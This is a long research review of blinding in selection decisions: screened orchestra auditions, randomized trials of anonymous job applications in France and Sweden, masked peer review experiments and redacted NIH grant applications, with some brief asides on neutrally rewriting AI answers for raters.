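A French team collected records from 13 permanent orchestras for 2001 to 2021, covering 322 competitions, 5,298 musicians and 12,521 performances. *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, the team's 2024 paper (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues), examines whether jurors favour musicians who fit the usual image of their instrument. In 2018 women held 1% of trombone posts and 85% of harp posts in French orchestras.

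The design compares women's and men's chances of passing a round with and without a screen. It also checks whether the effect of the screen depends on how many women already play the instrument. An orchestra that was generally friendlier to women would raise their chances on both the horn and the violin, so that friendliness should not distort the result.

Behind the screen, women did better than men on instruments that mostly men play, and vice versa. Parodi and colleagues attribute this to selection during training. A girl who persists with the trombone against expectations probably has to be very good, so the women who reach a trombone audition are stronger on average than the men.

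Juries that could see the players tended to choose the sex already in the majority on that instrument. Parodi and colleagues estimate that when women's share of an instrument's players rises by 10% (presumably ten percentage points), a woman's odds of passing an unscreened round, relative to a man's, rise by a factor of 1.47. If that rate held across the range, her relative odds would be about five times as high on the viola, where women hold 51% of posts, as on the French horn, where they hold 8%.

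If this is right, the screen would help women on the horn and men on the flute, and the two effects could cancel out in an average over the whole orchestra. Goldin and Rouse could hardly have found this pattern, because fewer than 4% of the brass and percussion players in their roster sample of new hires were women.

The French estimate has its own weak points. Parodi and colleagues dropped all first rounds, where most candidates are eliminated, and any round that followed an unscreened one. They then kept one randomly chosen performance per musician, which left 1,339 of more than 12,000 performances. They also assume that jurors who can't see the players judge musical quality without bias, so that those who advance are better than those who don't.

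Parodi and colleagues also assume that candidates do not choose competitions by whether there is a screen. This is more plausible in France than in the United States. French jobs are scarce, so musicians enter every competition they can, and orchestras hear nearly everyone who registers. Most candidates in the American records paid their own way to travel long distances, so they had more reason to avoid auditions they thought unfair. But Goldin and Rouse's explanation requires the opposite assumption, that the screen attracted different applicants, and neither team could test its assumption directly.

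All 24 French orchestras that answered a questionnaire from Ravet and colleagues now use a screen in the first round, but only four keep it throughout. Some of the people who run the auditions were more concerned with whether to add an interview or lengthen the trial period. They wanted the best player on the day but also someone who would fit into a section for decades, and a screen hides any sign of that fit.

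### Asian musicians in American orchestras

Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, reused the American rosters to ask whether the screen also helped Asian musicians. Goldin and Rouse had replaced the orchestras' names with letters in their table of adoption dates, so Fang and O'Flaherty wrote to the archives and identified eight of the 11. They used lists of characteristic Asian surnames to classify the players in those eight from 1931 to 1995.

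Asian players' share of an orchestra was 0.57 percentage points higher in years with a screen, with a standard error of 0.14. That is about half a musician in an orchestra of 100, though these orchestras rarely had more than five or six Asian members. In a separate analysis of hiring, orchestras hired nearly four times as many Asian musicians with a screen as without one. Both results are far more than two standard errors from zero.

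Fang and O'Flaherty's results for Asian players are less secure than they look. The analysis of shares treats each orchestra in each year as a separate observation, although membership barely changes from year to year, so the standard error is probably too small. Fang and O'Flaherty allowed for changes that affected all orchestras equally but, unlike Goldin and Rouse in their analysis of women, did not give each orchestra its own trend. An orchestra in a city with a growing Asian population might have hired more Asian players with or without a screen. The timing also fits only loosely. The share of Asian players began to climb around 1985, but at least seven of the 11 orchestras were already using screens in preliminary rounds by 1979. Slow turnover could explain part of the delay.

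The rosters do not list people who auditioned and failed, so Fang and O'Flaherty cannot say whether more Asian musicians applied or the same number had better luck. They argue that discrimination was probably involved either way, because auditions are expensive and someone who expects unfair treatment may stay at home. They imagine orchestras whose juries would treat women and Asians fairly but whose signs tell them not to apply. Taking down the signs would increase hiring of both groups. This is a good reason for an orchestra to use a screen, but the increase would not show that jurors had judged anyone differently.

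### What audition records leave out

In both countries the lists record who advanced, but not who played best. In lens model terms, researchers have the judgements and one cue, the player's sex, but not the criterion. They can estimate whether hiding the cue changed the outcome, but not whether it made the choice more accurate. Parodi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that decisions made behind the screen are the accurate ones, which a test of masking would have to establish.

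Goldin and Rouse come closest to checking whether sex was a valid cue when they compare men's and women's leave and length of service. One possible justification for preferring men was that women would take more leave or move on sooner, and a great orchestra depends on long experience of playing together. In the rosters from 1960 to 1996, women took an average of 0.067 leaves a year and men 0.061, a difference that could easily be chance, and length of service was nearly the same. So a conductor who treated sex as a sign of commitment was probably wrong. These figures cover only the women whom orchestras hired, and they don't show whether sex helped the jury predict how well a candidate would play.

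Orchestras also adopted other reforms around the time they introduced the screen. In the 1970s and 1980s they began to advertise openings widely, often drawing more than 100 applicants where they had once considered fewer than 20, and committees of players took over much of the conductor's power. In a comparison over time, some of the effect of these changes is counted as the screen's effect, unless the orchestras that were later to adopt the screen made the other changes when the rest did.

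Above all, major orchestras hire too few people. Suppose the true effect were the one in the same-musician comparison, with 2.7% of women winning the job behind a screen and 1.7% without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 3,400 auditions by women in each condition. Goldin and Rouse had 445 and 599. Even the larger gap in preliminary rounds would take about 330 per condition, against their 112 and 93. (Both calculations treat auditions as independent, and a comparison of the same women under both conditions could need fewer.)

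The effect of rewriting AI answers is easier to study than the effect of an audition screen, because a researcher can show thousands of raters the same pair of answers in original and rewritten forms, while no musician can give exactly the same performance with and without a screen.

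## Randomized trials of anonymous job applications

Between 2009 and 2011, France's public employment service randomly removed names from some of the applications it forwarded to employers. Economists who studied the trial found that anonymous résumés lowered the chances of minority candidates, the group the policy was meant to help.

### The French experiment

In 2006 France passed a law requiring employers to remove names and addresses from job applications, but the government never enforced it. In 2009 the government tried a voluntary scheme, run by the employment service, Pôle emploi. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates that scheme. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies, summarizes the design and main figures in *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France*.

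Pôle emploi offers employers a free first screening of applicants. The researchers invited every firm that asked for this service, had more than 50 employees and was advertising a job lasting more than three months. Of these firms, 1,005 (62%) agreed to take part. For each vacancy, a Pôle emploi agent selected the applicants whose skills matched the job. After this screening, the researchers assigned the vacancy, with its whole pool of résumés, to either the anonymous procedure or the usual one.

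In the anonymous procedure, the agency deleted the applicant's name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children, and left the rest of the résumé unchanged. Firms in both groups also received applications from other sources, so the trial usually masked only some of the applicants for a job. The researchers tracked 1,268 candidates for 598 vacancies through administrative records and telephone surveys.

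Anonymity changed whom the firms interviewed and hired, but not how many people they chose or how long they took. The interview rate of minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than that of other candidates under the usual procedure and 13 points lower under the anonymous one. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Since the number of interviews stayed the same, some interviews that would have gone to minority candidates went to others instead.

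If employers interviewed a tenth of the candidates, and equal numbers of minority and other candidates went through each procedure, the change in the interview gap would have a standard error of roughly 3.4 points. The true figure is probably larger, because an employer's decisions about candidates for the same job are linked, but a change of 10.7 points is still hard to attribute to chance. If employers hired 3% of candidates, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 3.7-point change in the hiring gap is only borderline significant.

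Anonymity did remove some bias in the trial, even though minority candidates lost out. An earlier working paper by the same team reports that women gained somewhat. According to The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a news report on the findings, anonymity also weakened recruiters' tendency to recruit people of their own sex and young recruiters' tendency to recruit young people.

### Why minority candidates lost ground

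Behaghel and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of firm that volunteered and to how recruiters read weak points in a résumé.

The researchers could examine the first explanation because they had also collected data on firms that declined to take part. Participants and decliners were similar in most observed characteristics, but when both used ordinary résumés, participants were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates. Hiding names in the participating firms therefore mostly removed an advantage for those candidates. The firms with the strongest bias against minority candidates were probably among the 38% that refused, and the experiment doesn't show what anonymity would have done there. A compulsory scheme might have helped minority candidates on average.

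Self-selection explains why anonymity had little discrimination to remove, but not how the volunteers were using the names. They might have wanted a more diverse workforce and given every minority candidate the same advantage. Or they might have treated a foreign name or an address in a poor district as a reason to excuse a weak point, such as a period out of work, that would count heavily against someone else. The Connexion's report gives other examples, including mistakes in French and a lack of experience. An anonymous application still shows these weak points but hides the name and address that might have led a recruiter to excuse them.

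If recruiters gave all minority candidates the same bonus, a period out of work should hurt a minority candidate's chances as much as anyone else's, whereas if they made allowances, it should hurt them less. J-PAL reports that participating firms did attach less importance to interrupted work histories and other negative signals for minority candidates. This supports the idea that recruiters made allowances, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because the researchers could randomize anonymity but not gaps in work history. Minority candidates with gaps may have had other strengths that the recruiters noticed.

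Such an allowance can be accurate. In 2009 the unemployment rate in France was 15% among immigrants and 8% among non-immigrants, so a spell without work was weaker evidence about an immigrant's reliability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that equally many majority and minority candidates apply, that a quarter of each group are unreliable, and that 60% of unreliable candidates have a gap in their work history. Among reliable candidates, 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority have a gap, because the minority has more trouble finding jobs. A recruiter who knows these rates and sees the names would estimate that a candidate with a gap has a 67% chance of being unreliable if they are from the majority and 40% if they are from the minority. Without the names, the recruiter would have to use 50% for both.

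In this example, anonymity makes minority candidates with a gap look worse than the evidence warrants, and majority candidates with a gap look better. Minority candidates without a gap benefit slightly, since their estimated chance of being unreliable falls from 16% to 14%. The effect on minority candidates overall depends on how many have gaps and how close they are to the interview threshold.

The French recruiters may have been making an accurate adjustment like this one, or been more generous than the facts justified. Researchers would need data on the candidates' job performance to tell which, but the trial measured only interviews and hiring.

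Neutral rewriting could remove context in a similar way. A rater may forgive a casual one-line answer for omitting its reasons, since casual writers often omit them. If a rewriter makes the answer formal, the same omission could look like ignorance. No one in the French trial was judging writing style, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a rewriter can make an answer look worse without changing any of its claims.

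### The Gothenburg pilot

An earlier Swedish study reached a more favourable result. The city of Gothenburg used anonymous applications in parts of its administration from October 2004 to June 2006, mainly in the hope of hiring more immigrants. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, collected the records of 3,529 applicants for 109 job openings, mostly in schools, preschools, health care and social services.

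Applicants for jobs with anonymous hiring submitted their ordinary application along with a form that asked only for education, work experience, current employment and anything else relevant. The instructions told them not to name their school or university, since that would have revealed the origin of many immigrants. Personnel staff numbered the forms, checked them for identifying details and passed them to the hiring manager. Once the manager had chosen whom to interview, the staff handed over the full applications.

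The form put every candidate's credentials into the same format, which removed the covering letter, the layout and most of the applicant's own prose, so it comes closer to neutralization than the French procedure. It also seems to have changed what managers relied on. Having the type of education that the advertisement asked for mattered significantly more in the anonymous jobs. Åslund and Nordström Skans suggest that formal qualifications matter more when managers no longer get softer impressions from a letter. They also warn that someone with a degree from a prestigious foreign university and an international career would probably look worse on such a form.

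The procedure did not always keep applicants anonymous. About 11% of the forms named a place of education, some applicants telephoned the manager, and managers said they could identify some candidates. In the early months, staff in some cases converted ordinary applications into anonymous ones by hand, which took far too much work, so the city moved to the standard form. When Åslund and Nordström Skans excluded applications with signs that anonymity had failed, the results stayed much the same.

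### Two districts against one

In Gothenburg, two city districts, Centrum and Kortedala, volunteered to use the anonymous procedure and did so for 62 openings. A third, Gunnared, kept its normal practice and supplied 47 openings for comparison, so jobs were not assigned at random. Åslund and Nordström Skans compared applicants for the same job, adjusting for education, experience, language errors and other details. They then tested whether the gap between men and women, or between people of Swedish and non-Western origin, differed when applications were anonymous.

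The table gives each group's chance of success relative to the reference group, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Group and outcome | Named jobs | Anonymous jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men, interview | −6.0 (2.2) | +2.8 (2.6) | +8.8 (3.4) |
| Non-Western relative to Swedish origin, interview | −8.9 (2.5) | −0.4 (3.3) | +8.4 (4.1) |
| Women relative to men, job offer | −3.8 (1.5) | +2.9 (1.4) | +6.7 (2.1) |
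| Non-Western relative to Swedish origin, job offer | −2.1 (0.8) | −2.4 (1.8) | −0.3 (2.0) |

Managers offered an interview to about 19% of all applicants, so a penalty of 8.9 percentage points for non-Western applicants is large. Åslund and Nordström Skans note that the penalty is close to what Swedish researchers had found by sending employers matching applications under Swedish and Middle Eastern names. Where applications were anonymous, neither group faced a significant gap in interview offers.

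The comparison depends on what would have happened in Centrum and Kortedala without the anonymous form. The Swedish pilot is less likely than the French trial to have drawn in managers who already favoured immigrants, because personnel offices volunteered for it, while individual managers chose whom to interview. A survey after the pilot also found little support for the method among managers in the anonymous districts, where 24% viewed it positively and 60% negatively, compared with 32% and 20% in Gunnared.

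But the named jobs all came from one district, Gunnared. Goldin and Rouse's records of preliminary auditions have the same weakness. Gunnared was the poorest of the three districts, and 48% of its residents were foreign-born, compared with about 15% in Centrum. Its openings drew an average of 45 applicants, against 23 for the anonymous jobs, perhaps because the anonymous form took extra effort. The anonymous group also included 11 management posts, and the named group only one. Åslund and Nordström Skans weighted the jobs to make the two groups comparable. Without the weights, the penalty for non-Western origin in the named jobs was smaller.

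Some checks do support their reading. The results held when they used only hirings after November 2005, when the districts had stopped choosing which jobs to include. The benefit to non-Western applicants was also somewhat stronger in Kortedala, whose population is more like Gunnared's, than in Centrum. The opposite would have been more likely if differences between the districts' populations had produced the result.

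Åslund and Nordström Skans suggest that the comparison jobs may be unnecessary. Earlier research had shown that women and immigrants are at a disadvantage in Swedish hiring, so they consider the absence of a gap in the anonymous jobs a strong sign that the method works. The later French trial makes this argument look weak. Participating firms there gave minority candidates nearly the same chance of an interview as others even when names were visible, so anyone who had seen only a small gap under anonymity would have credited the procedure with something the firms were already doing.

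### From interview to job offer

Anonymity in hiring is temporary. In Gothenburg, the manager received the full application before interviewing the candidate. A biased employer can still reject the candidate at that point, so more interviews may not lead to more jobs.

In the Swedish data, anonymity raised non-Western applicants' relative chance of an interview by 8.4 points, but its estimated effect on their chance of a job offer was −0.3 points, with a standard error of 2.0. Åslund and Nordström Skans suggest that the interview stage may have erased the earlier gain, but they add that the data are too uncertain to establish this. The data contain 684 people with interview offers and 167 job offers, so roughly a quarter of interviews led to an offer. At that rate, 8.4 points more interviews would produce only about 2 points more job offers, and the estimate is compatible with both that increase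 and no increase.

For women, by contrast, the gain in job offers was larger than the gain in interviews can explain. By the same arithmetic, an 8.8-point higher chance of an interview should have raised their chance of an offer by about 2 points, but the estimated gain is 6.7. Most of the gain therefore came after managers knew which applicants were women. Among people invited to interview for the named jobs, women were 15.7 points less likely than men to receive an offer. In the anonymous jobs, this gap shifted 24.1 points in women's favor, with a standard error of 8.5.

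Hiding a candidate's sex at the first stage seems unlikely to explain such a large difference at the second, when managers in all three districts knew it. If managers in Gunnared had held women to a higher standard when choosing interviewees, the women they invited should have been stronger than the men and done better at interview, but they did worse. A more likely explanation is that managers in Centrum and Kortedala were already more willing to hire women. If so, women there would have had a smaller disadvantage even with names on the applications, and the estimated effect of anonymity on interviews is also too high. Åslund and Nordström Skans advise caution when comparing only interviewees, because the two procedures select different people.

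Swedish law allowed employers to prefer the under-represented sex when candidates had equal credentials, and about 85% of the districts' employees were women. Some of the preference for men in the jobs with named applications could therefore have been lawful positive action, which an anonymous form would block. The data don't distinguish this from ordinary discrimination.

Anonymizing only the first stage of hiring may do little for a group's chances of being hired if it gains interviews, but is likely to reduce them if it loses interviews. Employers can still reject a candidate who got an interview because of anonymity, whereas they cannot hire someone they never invited. The French results fit this pattern, since minority candidates who lost interviews under anonymity also lost jobs.

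### Trials in Germany and Australia

In Germany, the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency organized a pilot in which eight private and public employers used anonymous applications for about a year from late 2010 and received more than 8,500 of them. *Anonymous Job Applications in Europe* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann) discusses it alongside the French and Swedish schemes. Women and applicants from immigrant families had roughly the same chance of an interview as others. But the organizers did not randomize, so the pilot is better evidence that large employers can use anonymous applications than that doing so changed whom they invited.

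The same three economists ran a smaller randomized experiment at a European research institute that was hiring people with new PhDs in economics. They removed details such as name, gender, age and nationality from the applications of a random share of the applicants. Anonymity made no overall difference to the chance of an interview. Women were more likely than men to get an interview with ordinary applications, but not with anonymous ones.

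An Australian trial in 2017 had a similar result. The government's behavioural economics team asked more than 2,000 public servants to shortlist invented candidates for a senior post, with or without names and other identifying details. When they saw these details, they were about 3% more likely to shortlist women and about 3% less likely to shortlist men. They also favoured minority candidates. Anonymity would have worked against a policy of promoting more women, at least in this part of the civil service.

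In the Australian trial, many people judged the same applications under both conditions, which avoids a problem in the Swedish pilot. But no one was going to get the job, and people who are only shortlisting on paper may be more generous to under-represented groups than people who will have to work with the person they choose. The trial also had no interviews, so it can measure only the first stage of hiring.

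In *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, an IZA World of Labor review of the evidence for policymakers, Rinne concludes that anonymous applications can reduce discrimination only where there is a lot of it, and that they may just postpone it. They can also get in the way of affirmative action and other efforts to increase diversity. The personnel department in Gunnared considered the method a hindrance to its own work on diversity before the pilot had finished.

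According to an earlier edition of the IZA World of Labor review, the full potential of anonymous applications depends on there being no broad structural differences between groups of applicants. This condition bears directly on the French result. If members of one group have more gaps in their work histories for reasons outside their control, an anonymous résumé still shows those gaps but hides the reasons for them.

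France dropped its policy on anonymous job applications in 2015. But in Britain, graduate employers responsible for 1.8 million jobs committed to name-blind hiring after a speech that year by David Cameron, then prime minister, according to the policy website Apolitical.

### Who applies, and who turns out well

Anonymous applications, like screened auditions, may change who applies. Åslund and Nordström Skans suspected that the extra form in Gothenburg put off people who thought their chances were poor. In their data, non-Western applicants for anonymous jobs had slightly weaker credentials, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference was real, the estimates for that group would be too low. The French design avoided this problem because the agency chose the candidates before anyone knew which procedure the vacancy would get.

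Effort may matter more to applicants than anonymity itself. *More Than Bias Reduction?* (2026) found that potential applicants preferred anonymized résumés to standardized forms and liked traditional résumés least. This is consistent with the Swedish figures because people in Gothenburg had to fill in the form on top of the ordinary application, whereas applicants do no extra work when an agency deletes their names.

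Like the audition records, these studies cannot show whether masking made the choice more accurate, because none of them tracked how the chosen people did afterwards. In research, evaluators' scores can be checked against applicants' later work. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) reports that hiding researchers' names from evaluators narrowed the differences linked to the rank of their institutions, and that the scores still predicted future citations and publications. If the names had given evaluators useful information, the masked scores should have predicted less well.

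## Trials and field experiments of masked peer review

Masking is easier to test in peer review than in auditions or job applications. An editor can send the same manuscript to some reviewers with the authors' names on it and to others without them, and years later anyone can look up how often other researchers cited the paper. Some researchers have tested whether masked reviewers write better reviews, and others whether masking stops reviewers from favouring certain authors.

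### Do masked reviewers write better reviews?

An early trial gave the result most favourable to masking. McNutt and colleagues (1990), in *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, sent each of 127 manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* to two outside reviewers. They removed the authors' and institutions' names from one reviewer's copy, chosen at random. On a five-point scale, the masked reviews scored 3.5 for quality and the others 3.1. If the scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point, that gap is roughly three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

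Later trials did not reproduce this result. Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, describe three from 1998. Justice and colleagues studied five biomedical journals, four of which normally showed reviewers the authors' names. For some manuscripts they masked one of the two reviewers, and neither the editors nor the authors noticed a significant difference in the quality of the reviews. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested masking on 527 consecutive manuscripts at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and found that it had little effect on review quality and no significant effect on whether reviewers recommended publication. Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted, added eight weaknesses in design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to reviewers. Masked reviewers found no more of the weaknesses than the others did.

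McNutt's masked reviewers may have taken more care because they knew they were in an experiment. Largent and Snodgrass pass on the suggestion that anyone who received a manuscript without names would have realized this. According to PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*, the *BMJ* trial had a separate control group who did not know about the trial, so the other reviewers presumably did. If masked and unmasked reviewers both took extra care, both sets of scores would have risen, leaving no gap between them.

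The results may also depend on how quality was measured. McNutt and colleagues relied on editors' judgments of quality, and an editor may be impressed by a review's length or tone. Godlee counted the planted weaknesses that reviewers noticed.

Sample size explains less of the disagreement than it might seem to. PLOS Blogs counts 118 manuscripts in Justice's trial, fewer than in McNutt's, and 467 in the *BMJ* trial. Of those 467, 158 were in the control group, which leaves about 300 for the main comparison. PLOS Blogs cites a 2016 meta-analysis that included all three trials and found no effect of masking on review quality or rejection rates, but the confidence interval was wide and the studies differed a lot. Masking may therefore improve reviews at some journals, but there is no good evidence that it helps reviewers find errors.

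### Does the name change the verdict?

Reviewers can find the same number of errors and still reach different verdicts. In a trial summarized by Medical Xpress in *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), Okike and colleagues wrote a fake manuscript with five subtle errors and sent it to 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal. Some reviewers saw the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and the rest saw no names. Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of the others. Those who saw the names also rated the methods more highly. But the two groups found about the same number of errors, so the names seem to have made reviewers more forgiving.

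*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) found an even larger effect by sending reviewers for a finance journal a real paper by two authors of very different standing. Vernon Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, according to *What's in a name*, a set of slides by team member Palan. Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student, had 42. Each reviewer saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

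Invited reviewers were also more willing to review the paper when the invitation named Smith. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the team left the name out of the invitations for the three groups it compared. The experiment used only one paper and two extreme reputations, so most authors' names probably have a much smaller effect.

Because everyone read the same paper, these differences show how much weight reviewers gave to the name. That weight may have been justified, since laureates' papers may usually be better. Testing whether it was requires many real papers and some later measure of their quality.

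### Field experiments with real submissions

Blank (1991) ran the best-known early field experiment at the *American Economic Review*, where every other paper submitted over two years went through double-blind review. Largent and Snodgrass report that the journal accepted 15% of men's papers when reviewers saw the authors' names and 11% when they did not. Women's acceptance rate was 3.8 percentage points below men's when reviewers saw the names and 1 point below when they did not. The change in the gap was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were too few papers by women.

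Institutional rank produced a clearer pattern. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal*, a study of a later experiment, reuses Blank's acceptance rates:

| Authors' institution | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 28.2% | 29.5% |
| Rest of the top 20 | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Next group | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Lowest-ranked | 7.1% | 6.2% |

Masking made little difference to acceptance rates for authors at the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions, and rates fell most for the groups in between. A respected affiliation may have decided the outcome for borderline papers. The gap between the top 20 institutions and the rest narrowed only from 13.5 to 11.5 percentage points, because masking lowered acceptance rates for both groups.

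The organizers of the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM), a selective computer science meeting, tested both procedures on every paper, whereas Blank had used only one per paper. Four committee members reviewed each paper, two from a pool who could see the authors' names and two from a pool who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. The organizers found no significant bias against women. WSDM adopted double-blind review the following year.

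These estimates may be too high. Tomkins and colleagues, who ran the experiment, used the masked reviewers' scores to adjust for each paper's quality, then tested whether fame still predicted the other reviewers' recommendations. But the average of two masked scores is a noisy measure of quality. If famous authors write better papers, the adjustment will miss some of that difference, which will show up in the test as favouritism. Later simulations found that the test can give wrong results when fame and quality are correlated and the masked scores are noisy. Uchida adds that reviewers chose which papers to bid for, so the two groups may have chosen differently. Reviewers who could see the names bid for 22% fewer papers and were more likely to bid for papers from top institutions.

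A smaller trial suggests the opposite about reputation. Largent and Snodgrass report that, at the *Journal of Developmental and Behavioral Pediatrics*, Fisher and colleagues (1994) found that authors with more previous articles got significantly better scores from masked reviewers, but not from reviewers who saw their names. Fisher and colleagues suggested that the masked reviewers had recognized better work, while biases had affected the reviewers who saw names. But the trial had only 57 manuscripts, so a correlation between authors' publication records and their scores would have a standard error of about 0.13. One correlation could easily be significant and the other not, even if the true difference between them were small.

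Researchers have also compared a journal or conference before and after it changed its review policy, but this is a weak substitute for an experiment. Largent and Snodgrass describe two such studies, of a biology journal and a database conference. In each case, a second team analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

### The *Functional Ecology* trial

The largest single-journal randomized trial ran at *Functional Ecology* from 2019 to 2022. The British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* reports that all authors submitted manuscripts without names, and the journal added the authors' details to a random half. The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024) gives around 3,700 submissions. PLOS Blogs lists 1,432 manuscripts, presumably those that editors sent out for review.

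When reviewers knew who the authors were, they favoured papers whose first authors lived in richer countries or in countries with higher English proficiency. When they did not know, papers did about equally well wherever the authors lived. The gap should have remained after masking if reviewers had been reacting to weak English in the manuscripts, so they seem to have been influenced more by who the authors were than by the prose. Masking made no difference to how men and women fared.

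In her PLOS Blogs article on the trial, Hilda Bastian is less confident in the result than the researchers who ran it. All three were editors of the journal, and she could find no published protocol that fixed the analyses in advance. The main analyses count both an invitation to revise and a rejection that allowed a new manuscript as successes, and at least one of the results on prestige is significant only when the two are combined. The trial followed papers only until the decision after the first round of review, so it did not measure how masking changed what the journal published. Bastian still accepts that masking appeared to reduce prestige bias at this journal. The society found the evidence strong enough to begin moving all its journals to mandatory double-blind review.

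### Redacted grant applications

Black scientists who applied for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 2000 and 2006 were 55% as likely as white scientists to receive one. An advisory group told the agency to find out whether anonymous applications would help. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that followed.

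The team used 1,200 applications that NIH panels had already reviewed. Of these, 400 came from Black applicants, 400 from white applicants with similar scores, fields and career stages, and 400 from white applicants chosen at random. Contract staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details from a copy of each application. Three new reviewers then scored the original and three others scored the redacted copy. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

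| Applicants | Original | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction halved the gap between Black and matched white applicants, from about 0.23 points to 0.12, but only because white applicants' scores got worse. Black applicants' scores did not improve. The difference in redaction's effect on Black and white applicants was not statistically significant in the main test planned in advance, which used the matched groups (p = 0.17). It was significant in a secondary analysis that used the randomly chosen white applicants.

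Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reviewers may have given well-known applicants and institutions extra credit, a halo effect that redaction removed. Or redaction may have damaged the applications, because applicants had written them expecting reviewers to know who they were. A leading user of some technique, for example, might have relied on their name instead of describing the method. In that second case, masking would have no lasting effect, because applicants would learn to write for reviewers who did not know them.

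Like the anonymous résumés in France, the redacted applications may have lost context that readers needed, which is also a risk of neutral rewriting. Redacting each application took two to eight hours, and checking it took another two to four.

Another experiment with NIH proposals found no race or gender bias. According to The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review*, researchers put invented names suggesting a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman on 48 proposals and sent them to several hundred scientists. But the NIH had already funded all 48, so they were probably all strong. Largent and Snodgrass cite research in which raters judged the same work under a man's or a woman's name. The name had almost no effect when the work was good and a somewhat larger effect when it was of medium quality. Names may therefore matter most for proposals near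 the funding line.

Masking did not close the gender gap at the Gates Foundation, a case Ballantyne and Celniker discuss. In *Is Blinded Review Enough*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray found that reviewer differences, topics and earlier measures of the applicants' quality did not explain the gap. It stopped being statistically significant only when they adjusted for the wording of titles and descriptions.

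### Bias, reliability and validity

These experiments mostly measure bias, a systematic difference in scores caused by something other than the quality of the work. Masking acts directly only on bias, and not on reliability or validity. Reliability is how closely reviewers of the same work agree. Validity, which is called achievement in the lens model, is how closely their scores track the work's quality.

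Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues examined all three in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), using the 2018 meeting of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. Researchers submitted 530 abstracts of up to 600 words for 108 talks. The team randomly assigned about half of the 113 reviewers to see the authors' names and the rest to review without them. Each abstract received at least three reviews with names and three without.

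Pleskac and colleagues then compared the abstracts that each procedure rated most highly and found that only 40% were the same. For a programme of 108 talks, that is about 43. Two lists of that length drawn at random would share about 22.

Noise could produce nearly all of this seemingly large effect of masking. In Uchida's experiment, the scores of two reviewers under the same procedure correlated at about 0.25. If Pleskac's reviewers agreed to the same extent, the average of three reviews would correlate at about 0.5 with the average of another three under the same procedure. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the top fifths of the two resulting lists would share only about 44% of their abstracts. So repeating either procedure with new reviewers might change the programme almost as much as switching from one to the other.

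In *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the study's publisher, Pleskac called the variation between reviewers "by far the strongest effect we saw". He suggested that organizers might pick a top group and then choose among them by lottery.

In a 1982 experiment that Largent and Snodgrass describe, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and less prestigious institutions. Journal staff or reviewers recognized three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. Peters and Ceci suspected a bias towards prestigious institutions, but noise in the journals' decisions could also explain the result. If journals reject 80% of submissions and their second decision on a paper is unrelated to their first, they would reject at least eight of nine papers about 44% of the time.

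### Why removing bias barely improves accuracy

A procedure can become fairer without becoming much more accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reviewer's score is the sum of the paper's quality (variance 1), the reviewer's own noise (variance 3) and, if names are visible, a bonus for known authors. Half of the authors are known, and their papers score 0.5 points higher than equally good papers by unknown authors. That is a quarter of a standard deviation, about the gap between students and senior researchers that Uchida measured.

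| | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a top-fifth score from one reviewer, known / unknown author | 23% / 17% | 20% / 20% |
| Correlation between two reviewers | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with quality, one reviewer | 0.496 | 0.500 |
| Correlation with quality, average of 3 reviewers | 0.696 | 0.707 |
| Correlation with quality, average of 100 reviewers | 0.957 | 0.985 |

Masking removes the unfairness, which matters a great deal to an unknown author. It hardly changes how accurately one reviewer's score reflects a paper's quality, because most of the error is noise. Using three reviewers instead of one improves accuracy far more than masking does.

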